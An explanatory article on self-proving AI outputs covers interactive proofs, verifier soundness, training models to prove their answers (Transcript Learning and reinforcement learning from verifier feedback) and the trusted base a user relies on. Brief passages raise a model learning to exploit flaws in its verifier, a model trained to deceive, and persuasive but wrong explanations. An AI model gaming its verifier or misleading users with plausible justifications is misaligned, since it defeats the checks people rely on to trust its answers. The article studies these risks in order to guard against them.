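# Self-proving AI outputs: whether checkable answers can replace trust in developers and benchmark scores

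## Average scores, single answers and interactive proofs

Self-proving AI outputs are answers that come with a proof that a simple, trusted program can check. The idea combines machine learning with complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. In the 1980s, complexity theorists developed interactive proofs, which let a weak computer check claims from a much more powerful, untrusted one. Users of AI models mostly rely on the developer's word and on the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The question is how far checking the answer itself can replace both.

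### A 90% score and one answer

Suppose a student puts an algebra question to a language model and gets the answer 42. She has read that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks. Should she believe that the answer to her question is 42? The example follows Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, and the trouble with the score lies in what it estimates. Write μ for the distribution that the test questions come from, F(x) for the correct answer to a question x, and y for the model's answer. The function F is the ground truth: it fixes which answers count as correct. A model is α-correct when

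Pr[y = F(x)] ≥ α,

where the probability runs over a random question x from μ and over any randomness in the model's answer. This is a statement about the whole distribution and about no particular x. If one test question in ten concerns inequalities, a model that gets every inequality wrong and everything else right scores 90%. So does a model that slips at random on a tenth of all questions. A student who asks the former about an inequality has no chance of a right answer, and the score gives her no hint of it.

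The score still has some use. If her question resembles a random draw from the benchmark and she knows nothing more about it, the odds are nine to one that the model's answer is right. But her exam may not resemble the benchmark, and odds may not be enough for her. *Self-Proving LLMs*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Gozon and Tian, 2026), gives the example of a patient facing a procedure with an average mortality of 1 in 100, who cares less about the average than about being the one who dies. Asking the model for an explanation doesn't settle the matter either. As Amit and colleagues point out, a model may argue for a wrong answer or fail to argue convincingly for a right one.

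In computer science, an average-case guarantee applies to a distribution of inputs as a whole, while a worst-case guarantee holds for every input, including the user's. Claims about "verified" AI can rest on either kind. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore examines whether the guarantees in earlier work limit false acceptance for every strategy a model might follow, or only the average error over a set of tasks.

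### Prover and verifier

An interactive proof gives a worst-case guarantee by splitting the work between a prover and a verifier. The prover, here the AI model, is powerful and untrusted. It makes a claim and tries to prove it. The verifier, V, is a simple, trusted program that questions the prover over one or more rounds and then accepts or rejects the claim. In the setting of Amit and colleagues, a person writes V by hand, rather than training it, and proves mathematically that it works.

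V has to satisfy two conditions. Completeness requires that there be an honest prover P₀ such that, for every question x,

Pr[V accepts (x, F(x)) after its exchange with P₀] = 1.

Soundness requires that for every prover P, every question x and every wrong answer y ≠ F(x),

Pr[V accepts (x, y) after its exchange with P] ≤ s.

Every correct answer has a proof that V accepts, and no prover can get V to accept a wrong answer with probability greater than s. This bound, called the soundness error, is tiny for a good verifier.

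Soundness is a strong guarantee mainly because it applies to every prover and every question. It holds even against provers that have unlimited computing power and have read V's source code, so it covers a model whose developer trained it to deceive. The only limit on a prover is that it can't see V's random choices in advance. The guarantee also covers the student's question, even if it is unlike anything in a benchmark.

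Completeness is a much weaker guarantee, since it requires only that some successful prover exist. Rejection is therefore weaker evidence than acceptance. If V accepts 42, then 42 is correct unless V has accepted it in error, which happens with probability at most s for any wrong answer. But 42 may still be correct if V rejects it, because the model may have botched the proof.

### Why checking can cost less than finding

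If checking an answer took as much work as solving the problem, V could solve the problem alone and ignore the prover. In *State of the Art Report*, a survey of verified computation, Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022) specify in their problem statement that the check should take much less effort than the computation.

Factoring shows how much less work it can take to check an answer than to find it. Finding a factor of 8,633 by trying primes in order takes 24 divisions, but checking that 8,633 is 89 times 97 takes one multiplication. For a well-chosen 600-digit number, a computer can still do the multiplication almost instantly, but no publicly known method can find the factors on an ordinary computer in any reasonable time. The pair of factors is a certificate, a short message that V can check without asking further questions. The class NP consists of the yes-or-no problems whose "yes"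 answers all have certificates of this kind.

Even a claim that no better solution exists can sometimes come with a certificate. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test language models as provers. One task is to find the largest flow through a network of pipes with limited capacities. The prover sends a flow and a cut, which divides the network into a part that contains the source and a part that contains the destination. V checks that no pipe carries more than its capacity and that whatever enters a junction also leaves it. It then compares the size of the flow with the total capacity of the pipes that lead across the cut. Any flow has to cross the cut, so if the two numbers are equal, no larger flow can exist. One of the networks has 402 points and 5,000 pipes, but V can check the answer by going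 through the list of pipes and doing simple additions and comparisons.

### A proof that two graphs differ

For other claims, nobody knows a certificate, but an exchange of several messages can help. The standard example concerns graphs, which consist of points and lines between some pairs of points. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one can turn it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by sending the renaming. To show that they are not, it would have to rule out every renaming, and for graphs with n points there are n! of them, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ when n is 20. According to Shu and colleagues, it is still unknown whether non-isomorphism always has a short certificate.

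*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) presents an interactive proof for graph non-isomorphism and proves that it works. The input is two graphs, G₀ and G₁, which the prover claims are not isomorphic. One round goes as follows.

1. V secretly flips a coin c, which comes up 0 or 1. It takes the graph G_c, renames its points at random and sends the result, H, to the prover.
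2. The prover replies with a bit b, which states whether H came from G₀ or from G₁.
3. If b differs from c, V rejects. Otherwise the next round begins, and V accepts after k rounds without a wrong reply.

For example, one graph could be a path, with four points joined in a row by three lines, and the other a star, with a central point joined by a line to each of three others. However V renames the points, only a copy of the star has a point with three lines, so an honest prover names the right graph in every round. The same holds for any two non-isomorphic graphs, since H is isomorphic to exactly one of them and a prover with enough computing power can find out which.

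Now let the claim be false, with G₀ and G₁ both paths under different names. Every H is a path as well. Exactly as many renamings lead from G₀ to H as from G₁ to H, so whatever H the prover receives,

Pr[c = 0 | H] = Pr[c = 1 | H] = 1/2.

H contains no information about the coin, and unlimited computing power cannot extract what is not there. A cheating prover gives the right reply with probability 1/2. V flips a fresh coin each time, so the cheat survives k rounds with probability 1/2ᵏ. That is 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds and less than 1 in 16 million after 24, the number of challenges that Shu and colleagues use. (In the original version V sends all the challenges at once, and the same bound holds.)

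V flips coins, renames points and compares bits, without working out whether the graphs are isomorphic. It gets strong statistical evidence that they differ, but no explanation of how.

The coin flips are necessary because if V asked predictable questions, the prover could work out the whole conversation beforehand and send it as a single message, reducing the interactive proof to a certificate. Goldreich and colleagues also report that interactive proofs that never accept a false claim work only for problems in NP, so going beyond NP requires some soundness error.

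### How far interactive proofs reach

The class IP contains every yes-or-no problem that has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long the computation takes. In a 1992 paper, Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. This class contains all of NP and, most researchers believe, much more, such as questions of the form "is there a move such that, for every reply, there is a move such that ...", which follow the pattern of a two-player game.

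One half of the theorem is fairly easy to prove. Gozon and Tian explain that the best possible prover can search through all the ways the conversation might go using polynomial memory. The harder half depends on arithmetization, which turns a logical formula into a polynomial, so that a claim about exponentially many cases becomes a claim about the polynomial's values.

The sum-check protocol shows why this helps. Suppose the prover claims that a polynomial g in m variables sums to K over all 2ᵐ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime p.

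The prover first sends a polynomial in one variable, which ought to be the same sum with the first variable left free. V checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to K. V then substitutes a random number r for the first variable, and the polynomial's value at r becomes the new total that the prover has to justify. After m rounds, only a single value of g remains to be checked, and V computes it itself.

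If K is wrong, the correct polynomial fails V's check, so the prover has to send a different one. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree in at most d places. Each round therefore turns the false claim into another false claim, except with probability at most d/p, and V catches the last one at the end. In the sum-check tasks of Shu and colleagues, m goes up to 400, d is at most 5 and p is 2⁶¹ − 1, which gives a soundness error below 2⁻⁵⁰ for a sum of up to 2⁴⁰⁰ terms.

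Gozon and Tian say, very informally, that essentially any problem anyone might want to solve lies in PSPACE, so a weak verifier could in principle check the answer of a strong and dishonest prover. The theorem applies only to problems with an exact ground truth, which excludes much of what people ask language models.

### Specifications, proof assistants and kernels

Much of the current work on checkable AI output uses a simpler arrangement, in which the prover gives the verifier one written proof to read. The verifier checks the proof against an exact formal statement, called the specification. For a sorting program, the specification might require that the output contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. Woodcock and colleagues describe program verification as a comparison between a program and a higher-level specification of what it should do. A proof assistant, such as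 Lean, is software in which people or AI models write formal statements and proofs for a machine to check. Much of its code only helps users find proofs. A small part, the kernel, makes the final check of every proof. A mistake in the search tools or in the model that wrote the proof therefore cannot by itself make a false statement pass, but a bug in the kernel can.

### From an honest prover to a trained model

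Completeness guarantees that an honest prover P₀ exists but does not supply one. The definition lets P₀ use unlimited computing power, and Gozon and Tian stress that it gives no method for computing P₀'s replies. Training a model to answer accurately does not automatically teach it to prove its answers. Amit and colleagues note that classical proof systems do not guarantee that even an "almost honest" prover can convince the verifier. In the sum-check protocol, for example, one wrong coefficient will almost certainly lead to rejection, even if the claimed total is right. Language models learn mostly from natural language, so the format is also unfamiliar to them. In the proof of IP = PSPACE, an honest prover has to send coefficients of polynomials.

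Shu and colleagues tested how well current models work as provers. They gave ten models, which could use tools and run code, 100 tasks with one attempt of up to 600 seconds at each. Forty of the tasks require a protocol with verifier challenges, such as graph non-isomorphism or sum-check. Every claim was true, so an honest prover could have got essentially all of them accepted. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 24 of the 40 and averaged 21.0 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.6. Kimi K3 passed 3. On another 24 tasks with practical checkers, including Lean and the program verifier Dafny, Claude 5 Sonnet did best, passing 19.

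Some failures had little to do with mathematics. Sol made execution errors, such as sending malformed messages or losing its place in the protocol, in 17.5% of its 40 interactive runs, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 45%. Terra also had trouble finding a strategy. When the researchers told it how each instance was built and suggested a strategy, its passes rose from 9 to 22, which still left 18 true claims without an accepted proof.

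These figures are a poor guide to how often a model could prove its answers in ordinary use, because Shu and colleagues kept a task only if at least one weaker model had failed it. They also kept only tasks that Sol could finish in time once it had seen the hidden structure and a reference solution, so impossible tasks do not explain the failures. Every claim was true, so the results measure the models' skill at proving and do not test the verifiers against cheating. The assurance against cheating comes from the mathematical proofs of soundness.

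The pass rates are also averages. The verifier's soundness holds for every input, but a model's success at proving its answers depends on which inputs it gets, and researchers can only estimate it over a distribution, as they do accuracy. Amit and colleagues call a model self-proving when it gives an answer and then proves it to a fixed verifier on a large enough share of inputs, and they propose ways to train such models.

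## How a model is trained to prove its own answers

### Verifiability and correctness

The definition of a self-proving model dates from 2024, and Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, published it at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It starts from a verifier V for a ground truth F and a distribution μ of questions. The model is written P_θ, where θ stands for the numerical parameters that training adjusts. It receives a question x, writes an answer y and then replies to V's questions about y. Its verifiability is

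ver(θ) = Pr[V accepts (x, y) after its exchange with P_θ],

where the probability runs over a random question x from μ, the model's own randomness and V's coin flips. The model is β-self-proving if ver(θ) ≥ β.

The correct answer F(x) does not appear in this formula. A tester who wants to measure accuracy needs an answer key, but verifiability can be estimated from questions and V alone. High verifiability nevertheless implies high accuracy, and the proof, which Gozon and Tian write out, takes a few lines. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. V can accept a right answer or a wrong one, so

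Pr[V accepts] = Pr[V accepts and y is right] + Pr[V accepts and y is wrong] ≤ p + s(1 − p) ≤ p + s.

The first term cannot exceed p, and soundness limits the second. For a β-self-proving model the left-hand side is at least β, and therefore

p ≥ β − s.

If a model is 0.96-self-proving and V has a soundness error of 1 in 1,024, the model gives the right answer to at least 95.9% of questions from μ. The true share may be higher, because the bound counts every rejected answer as wrong.

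Soundness depends only on V and holds for every question, while verifiability is a property of one model, measured against one verifier and one distribution of questions. If a developer trains a model on easy questions and a user asks hard ones, the model's verifiability may fall almost to zero. V would then reject nearly all of the model's answers, but it would be no more likely than before to accept a wrong one. Amit and colleagues suggest that after a rejection, the user can ask again or look for a better model.

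The definition also extends to questions that have several right answers or for which an approximate answer is enough. For example, someone counting the primes below a given number might accept an error of up to 1,000. Amit and colleagues introduce a threshold λ and a loss function, which is 0 for a right answer and rises towards 1 as the answer gets worse. An honest prover must be able to get any answer with loss 0 accepted, and V must reject any answer with loss above λ, except with probability s. V may accept or reject answers with a loss between 0 and λ, so acceptance shows only that the answer is close enough.

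### Proving a greatest common divisor

Amit and colleagues tried out their training methods on a small problem, the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers, which is the largest number that divides both. For 1071 and 462 it is 21. To prove this, the prover sends two more whole numbers, z₀ and z₁, which may be negative. V accepts the answer y if it passes two checks:

1. z₀ · 1071 + z₁ · 462 = y.
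2. y divides both 1071 and 462.

The prover can send −3 and 7. V computes −3 · 1071 + 7 · 462 = −3213 + 3234 = 21, which passes the first check. It then checks that 21 divides both numbers (1071 = 51 · 21 and 462 = 22 · 21), so it accepts.

The second check shows that 21 is a common divisor, and the first shows that no common divisor is larger. Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 also divides −3 · 1071 + 7 · 462 = 21, so it can't be greater than 21. The same argument works for any pair of numbers and any claimed answer, so V never accepts a wrong answer and its soundness error is exactly 0. Bézout's identity guarantees that suitable coefficients always exist, which gives completeness.

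Suppose a prover claims 7. The claim passes the second check because 7 divides both 1071 and 462. But both numbers are multiples of 21, so z₀ · 1071 + z₁ · 462 is a multiple of 21 for any integer coefficients, and the claim fails the first check because the sum can't equal 7. A prover who claims 42 can pass the first check by sending −6 and 14, because −6 · 1071 + 14 · 462 = 42. But the claim fails the second check because 42 does not divide 1071.

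V performs two multiplications, one addition and two divisions, and it sends no queries, so the coefficients are a certificate. Euclid's algorithm quickly finds both the GCD and the coefficients, so nobody needs a language model for this problem. The problem is useful as an experiment because researchers can produce unlimited correct proofs and see whether a network learns to write them.

### Transcript Learning

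Neural networks learn by following a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters most increases some quantity. Here that quantity is verifiability, but the verifier V is an ordinary program that ends by accepting or rejecting, and there is no general way to differentiate such a program. Amit and colleagues offer two ways around this problem.

Transcript Learning (TL) has the model imitate successful proofs. First, the trainer runs an honest prover against V on many questions and records each exchange as a transcript

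π* = (y, q₁, a₁, ..., q_R, a_R),

which contains the answer, V's questions and the prover's replies over R rounds. For the GCD, where V asks nothing, the transcript is just 21, −3, 7. The trainer then adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write the prover's part of each transcript.

A language model writes one token, a short piece of text, at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Let α_t be the probability that it gives to the t-th token of the prover's part, when it has everything before that token in front of it. The probability that the model reproduces the whole of the prover's part is the product of all the α_t. The average of this product over questions and transcripts is the agreement, A(θ), and its gradient is

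∇A(θ) = E[(∏ α_t) · Σ ∇log α_t],

where E denotes the average. The formula follows from the rule that the gradient of a probability P is P times the gradient of log P, together with the fact that the logarithm turns the product into a sum. At each step, the trainer draws one question and one transcript, computes the expression in the brackets and moves θ a little way in that direction. V's questions come from the transcript, so the model does not learn to write them.

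TL raises verifiability indirectly. Whenever the model reproduces an accepted transcript, V accepts, so A(θ) is never greater than ver(θ). It can be smaller because a claim may have many proofs. The coefficients 19 and −44 also prove that the GCD of 1071 and 462 is 21, and V would accept them, but they don't count toward A(θ) if the transcript has −3 and 7.

### Where the transcripts come from

In the theory of interactive proofs, the honest prover may use unlimited computing power, which no trainer has. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) defines a doubly-efficient interactive proof as one in which the honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier nearly linear time, while soundness still holds against cheating provers with unlimited power. Amit and colleagues point to constructions for broad classes of problems, including every problem solvable in polynomial time with less than linear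 memory. For these problems, the trainer can run the honest prover.

When proofs are too hard to find, the trainer may be able to start from a proof and build a question to fit it. Some cryptographic systems, for example, need a large prime p and the prime factors of p − 1. Factoring p − 1 is generally hard, so the trainer chooses the factors first, multiplies them, adds 1 and tests whether the result is prime. The factors 2, 3, 5 and 7 give 210, and 211 is prime, so the training pair is the question 211 and the proof 2, 3, 5, 7.

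Amit and colleagues acknowledge that questions made this way contain patterns from how they were generated, and that a model may learn those patterns instead of learning to solve the problem. It would then do well on questions from the same generator but badly on those users ask. The researchers recommend using varied generators and testing the model on questions from other sources.

Training a model can be worthwhile even if the trainer already has an honest prover, because the model may take less computation to run. Zhao and Kang (2026) give this reason in *Self-proving LLM (contd.)*, notes on an MIT lecture by Orr Paradise, one of the inventors of self-proving models. An honest prover has to handle every question, including the hardest, whereas the model only has to handle questions that tend to come up. The trainer only has to produce the transcripts and train the model once, and can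 then discard the honest prover.

### When Transcript Learning provably works

Amit and colleagues prove that TL produces a self-proving model under the following assumptions:

- V accepts every transcript in the training data.
- The prover sends at most C tokens in any exchange.
- The gradient of the log-probability of any token has length at most B₁.
- Some setting of the parameters, of length at most B₂, achieves an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2.
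- A(θ) is concave in θ, which means roughly that it has the shape of a single hill, so that a learner who keeps going uphill cannot get stuck on a lower peak.

If the trainer then uses at least

N = 4C²B₁²B₂²/ε²

transcripts and averages the parameters over all the steps, the expected verifiability of the result is at least 1 − ε.

The proof treats TL as stochastic gradient ascent, which increases the expected agreement step by step using noisy estimates of its gradient. Each estimate has length at most C · B₁, since the product of probabilities is at most 1 and the sum has at most C terms. A standard theorem then implies that the expected agreement falls short of the best achievable by at most C · B₁ · B₂/√N, which is ε/2 for the N above. The best achievable agreement may itself be up to ε/2 below 1, so the total shortfall from 1 is at most ε.

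According to this bound, doubling the length of a proof system's messages quadruples the number of transcripts needed, which is a reason to prefer short proofs. But the bound assumes that agreement is concave in the model's parameters, which is not true of real neural networks. Amit and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the assumption as a common way to simplify the analysis. For a language model, the theorem is a guide to what makes learning harder, but it does not guarantee that training will succeed. V's soundness does not depend on the theorem, and V rejects if training fails.

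### Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback

Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF) does without the honest prover. The model makes its own attempts, and the trainer reinforces the ones that succeed:

1. Draw a question x and let the model write an answer y.
2. Run V's side of the exchange and let the model reply to each question.
3. If V accepts, change θ so that the model becomes more likely to write the same tokens again. If V rejects, leave θ alone.

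The change in step 3 is a small multiple of Σ ∇log α_t, taken over the tokens that the model has just written. Let Acc be 1 if V accepts and 0 otherwise. Amit and colleagues show that

∇ver(θ) = E[Acc · Σ ∇log α_t],

so that on average RLVF climbs the gradient of verifiability itself, where TL climbs that of a lower bound. Any proof that V accepts counts, and a model that found 19 and −44 would get credit for them.

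RLVF omits the product of probabilities that appears in TL because the model writes the transcripts itself, so those it is likely to write already turn up more often. TL uses transcripts from outside, so the trainer has to include the probability that the model would have written them.

RLVF works well only if V already accepts some of the model's proofs. If V accepts one attempt in a million and the trainer makes 2,048 attempts per step, about 490 steps will pass, on average, before the model has anything to learn from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which inspired RLVF, people can comment on an attempt in detail, but their time is expensive. V costs almost nothing to run, but it gives only a yes or no at the end. Amit and colleagues propose training with TL until V accepts a reasonable share of proofs, then continuing with RLVF. They have no convergence theorem for RLVF.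 Because RLVF rewards whatever V accepts, the model could also learn to exploit a flaw in V.

### Writing out the intermediate steps

A proof can be short and still take a long calculation to find. Euclid's algorithm gets the coefficients for 1071 and 462 by repeated division, keeping track of how each remainder is made up from the original numbers:

147 = 1071 − 2 · 462

21 = 462 − 3 · 147 = −3 · 1071 + 7 · 462

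Dividing 147 by 21 then leaves no remainder, so the algorithm stops. In plain TL, the model has to write −3 and 7 straight away. In annotated TL, the training transcripts also contain numbers from the first T steps of the algorithm, and the model learns to write these before the coefficients. A trivial program then removes the annotations and passes only the coefficients to V, so errors in the annotations cannot weaken soundness.

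### Right answers without proofs

Amit and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with 6.3 million parameters from scratch on GCD problems only. The numbers went up to 10,000 and were sampled evenly on a logarithmic scale, so those between 10 and 100 came up about as often as those between 1,000 and 10,000. They tested the model on 1,000 pairs of numbers that were not in the training data.

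| Training | Right answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| TL | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| TL, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated TL | 98.6% | 96.0% |

V accepts no wrong answers here, so the difference between the last two columns is the share of pairs for which the model gave a right answer but failed to prove it. This share was 38.5% after plain TL and 2.6% after Annotated TL. On 1,000 questions, the Annotated TL model would give the user about 960 answers that are certainly right and 40 rejections, of which 26 would be right answers with a bad proof and 14 would be wrong answers. The model that learned only answers gets about 998 right, which is better on average, but the user can't tell which two are wrong.

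The loss of about one percentage point in accuracy may result from learning to prove, though with 1,000 test pairs the differences among the three provers are too small to mean anything. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) suggests a way to avoid such a loss when the verifier is itself a trained model. The method leaves the model that solves the problem unchanged and requires a separate prover to give the same answer in a form the verifier can check.

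RLVF was by far the slowest method. Its single run took four million iterations and more than a month on one graphics processor, while each of the runs that compared different amounts of annotation took about 75 minutes. RLVF clearly improved the model's verifiability, which reached 78.3%, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The paper puts the starting figure at 40% in one place and 48% in another, while its table of results suggests 60.3%.

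The proof is probably so much harder than the answer partly because the answer has shortcuts. The researchers wrote numbers in base 210, which is 2 · 3 · 5 · 7, so the last digit of a number shows whether any of these primes divides it. Earlier work by François Charton had found that transformers learn GCDs made up of the primes that divide the base. The coefficients have no such shortcut, because they depend on the whole chain of divisions. For 46 and 39, whose GCD is 1, they are −11 and 13. Coefficients that are nearly right also fail. If the prover sends −3 and 8 for 1071 and 462, V gets 483 and rejects.

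Amit and colleagues also trained models on 68 number bases and found that verifiability rose with the number of different primes that divide the base, but only by a few percentage points.

The researchers also tested whether the annotated models had only learned to write out the steps of Euclid's algorithm. Such a model would fail on any pair that needs more than the T steps it had learned to write, so the researchers calculated how many pairs need at most T steps. For every T they tried, the trained models proved more pairs than that, so the models must have learned to get from an unfinished calculation to the final coefficients.

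Small errors add up in longer proofs. *SCOPE* (2026) reports on a language model with 135 million parameters that got 96.4% of tokens right on held-out examples but produced no certified proof for any of 218 test problems. If each token had an independent 96.4% chance of being right and any mistake ruined the proof, a 100-token proof would succeed about one time in 40, and a 200-token proof about one time in 1,500. Compounding errors may not fully explain the failure, because the 96.4% figure comes from only 48 examples that resemble the training data, while the test problems were meant to require long chains of reasoning. Still, how closely a model's text resembles correct proofs is a poor guide to whether the model can prove anything.

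### Proofs and explanations

Chat models often justify their answers in words. Asked for the greatest common divisor (GCD) of 1071 and 462, a model might write, "Both numbers are divisible by 3 and by 7, so their greatest common divisor is 21." The answer is right and the explanation sounds plausible, but it shows only that 21 is a common divisor, not that there is no larger one. The same reasoning would also give 21 for 2142 and 924, whose GCD is 42.

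A formal proof is written in a fixed format and checked by a program that has itself been proved sound, so it doesn't matter how persuasive the proof is. When an explanation is in ordinary language, a person or another model has to decide whether to believe it, and no theorem limits how often a clever explanation will mislead them.

On the other hand, a formal proof need not explain anything. The numbers −3 and 7 prove that 21 is the answer, but they give a student little idea of how to find it and don't show how the model found it. In the GCD experiment, the model writes its answer before the annotations and coefficients, so the answer cannot have come from the calculation that follows it. The model may have guessed the answer even if its proof is accepted.

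The annotations help the model produce a proof but are not part of it. As Amit and colleagues note, they resemble the chain of thought that language models write before they answer.

### The relation to RLVR

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a method very similar to RLVF, has become a standard part of training language models. Its developers introduced it in November 2024 with the Tülu 3 family of models. According to Amit and colleagues, RLVR is an implementation of RLVF with an added penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. They present its success in mathematics, medicine and robotics as practical support for their theory.

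In both RLVF and RLVR, the model attempts an answer, a program checks it, and training reinforces what passes. This approach predates both methods. As Amit and colleagues say, RLVF is the decades-old policy gradient method with V's decision as the reward. The popularity of RLVR therefore shows that this kind of training can make models more capable, but it shows much less about whether they can prove their answers.

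The checks also serve a different purpose, because V checks each answer when a self-proving model is in use, a feature that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* singles out. In a typical use of RLVR, the program compares the model's final answer to a maths problem with an answer key that somebody has supplied for training. A user with a new question has no key, and the model has not learned to give her anything else that she could check.

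In *Self-Proving Models*, his MIT lecture slides, Paradise (2026) concedes that the verifiers in this line of work have "rarely been provably sound". He asks what happens to worst-case guarantees and lists "verifier hacking" as a question for further research.

### Larger tasks

The GCD model can prove only its GCD answers. With current methods, every new task needs its own verifier and its own trained model. Amit and colleagues name this as a limitation, and Paradise asks whether one model could learn to satisfy any verifier from some broad class if it were given the verifier along with the question.

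Proof assistants partly remove the need for a separate verifier for each task. A checker such as Lean's kernel can check a proof of any statement written in its language, so the task becomes part of the input and the verifier stays the same. Amit and colleagues note that models that write proofs for Lean and similar systems count as self-proving models for those systems. Researchers have trained models of this kind with far more than 6.3 million parameters.

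These models are trained in much the same way as models trained with TL and RLVF. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes the example of DeepSeek-Prover, a series of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The first version, with 7 billion parameters, learned from synthetic Lean proofs. Version 1.5 added rewards from the proof assistant and a search through possible proofs, and version 2 focused more on breaking a theorem into smaller goals. The paper attributes recent progress in the field more to the combination of generated data, verifier feedback and search than to better prediction of the next proof step.

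A model can also use Lean's rejections to correct its proofs, because Lean reports where a rejected proof went wrong. The largest model in *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025), with 32 billion parameters, solved 44 problems from PutnamBench, a set of several hundred university competition problems written in Lean. It solved 57 when it could revise its proofs using Lean's error messages. In *VeriLogic* (2026), on logical reasoning problems, successive rounds of repair raised the share of problems with an accepted proof from 42.3% to 76.4%. The share with an acceptable formal version rose from 58.0% to 99.6%, so nearly a quarter of the problems ended up with a formal version but no accepted proof.

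Such retries are harmless if the verifier never accepts a false claim. If its soundness error s is above zero, however, each attempt gives a wrong answer another chance to be accepted, and the probability of a false acceptance after k attempts can be as high as k times s.

Many tests of theorem provers give the model a statement already known to be true, so it only has to find a proof. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) is closer to the situation of the student, who hasn't been told the answer. A model may have several candidate answers to a competition problem, and testing them one at a time requires a separate call to the prover for each. The paper describes provers with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained to handle all the candidates jointly, so the number of calls doesn't grow with the number of candidates. They are trained first on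 5,000 worked examples, then with 200 steps of reinforcement learning in which Lean checks the proofs. Amit and colleagues recommend the same order for TL and RLVF.

These systems all use a written proof that a program reads once. The theory of TL and RLVF already covers interactive verifiers that ask random questions over several rounds, but the experiment that Amit and colleagues report has a single round in which V asks nothing. In March 2026 Paradise still listed practical self-proving models for sound verifiers, including some based on Lean, as future work. A Lean prover also needs its question written in Lean. Gozon and Tian treat translation from ordinary language as a separate problem, which training a model to prove its answers does not solve.

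## What a user can stop trusting when an answer can be checked

Suppose the student has put her question in formal terms, has a verifier V for it and uses a model that can usually prove its answers. The argument that she can act on an accepted answer without trusting the model's developer has four premises:

1. V is sound for its specification, with soundness error s.
2. The specification says what she wants to know.
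3. She runs the check herself, or someone independent of the developer runs it for her.
4. She acts only on answers that V accepts.

These premises imply that the user acts on any given wrong answer with probability at most s. A wrong answer is also wrong according to the specification (premise 2), so V accepts it with probability at most s (premise 1). The user sees V's own verdict (premise 3) and does nothing unless V accepts (premise 4). The bound holds whatever the developer or the model did, because soundness covers every possible prover.

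The bound limits the chance that V accepts any given wrong answer, but not the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If a dishonest model answers 10,000 questions, all wrongly, and s is 1 in 1,024, V may accept about ten answers, all of them wrong. With 24 coin flips per answer instead of ten, the chance that V accepts any of the 10,000 is below 0.06%. A user with many questions therefore needs a smaller s than a user with one.

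Premise 1 fails if V has a bug, and premise 2 fails if the formal statement differs from what the user meant. Premises 3 and 4 depend on who runs V and on what people do with its verdicts.

### What leaves the trusted base and what enters it

A user who relies on the developer's word has a large trusted base, which includes the developer's honesty, the training data, the model's weights (its numerical parameters) and any aims the model may have picked up in training. A fault in any of these can lead to a wrong answer that she has no way of noticing. Under the four premises, she no longer needs to trust any of them.

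In exchange, the user has to trust the specification, whoever wrote the verifier V and proved it sound, V's code, and the compiler and machine used to run it. This is a good exchange if the new items are small enough for people to examine.

*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) explores how small the trusted base of a proof checker can be. It describes a minimal checker for one application, machine code that comes with a proof that it is safe to run. The checker's trusted base was under 2,700 lines of code, compared with 50,000 to 200,000 for Java virtual machines, which also handle programs from untrusted sources. The first web browsers that could run Java averaged one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, a virtual machine would have between 17 and 67 such bugs and the checker about one. The estimate is crude, but it suggests that even a very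 small trusted base may contain a serious mistake.

The specification accounts for 1,865 of the checker's trusted lines and mostly describes how a Sparc processor executes instructions. Appel and colleagues explain that the axioms and the statement of the theorem must come from a trusted source, and that an adversary may supply only the proof. Otherwise, the adversary could add an axiom that makes anything provable, or choose an irrelevant theorem and prove that instead.

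The compiler is in the trusted base because it can turn a harmless-looking program into a harmful one. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1984 lecture in which Ken Thompson showed that a trojan horse in a compiler can copy itself into every later version without appearing in any source code. Someone reading V's source would find nothing wrong. To reduce this risk, Appel and colleagues used no software libraries and kept their checker small enough for people to inspect in machine language.

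Users no longer need to trust V's author if V comes with a proof of soundness that another trusted program checks. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote checkers for the answers of automated solvers, along with proofs that the checkers are sound. The proof assistant Isabelle and the program verifier Verus checked the proofs. A human reviewed the specifications but none of the generated code or proofs. Philipp lists the agents' code, tests and reports among the things that no longer need trust. The things that still need it include Isabelle's kernel, part of Verus, several compilers, the programs that read the input files, the specifications and the few lines of code that print the verdict.

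### Who writes and runs the verifier

Suppose the developer runs V on its own server and shows the student a green tick next to the answer 42. She can't tell whether V accepted the answer, whether the developer altered V, or whether V ran at all. Premise 3 fails, and she can trust the tick only as much as she trusts the developer. Amit and colleagues call the verifier the "anchor of trust" and describe it as a simple program hosted in a trustworthy environment.

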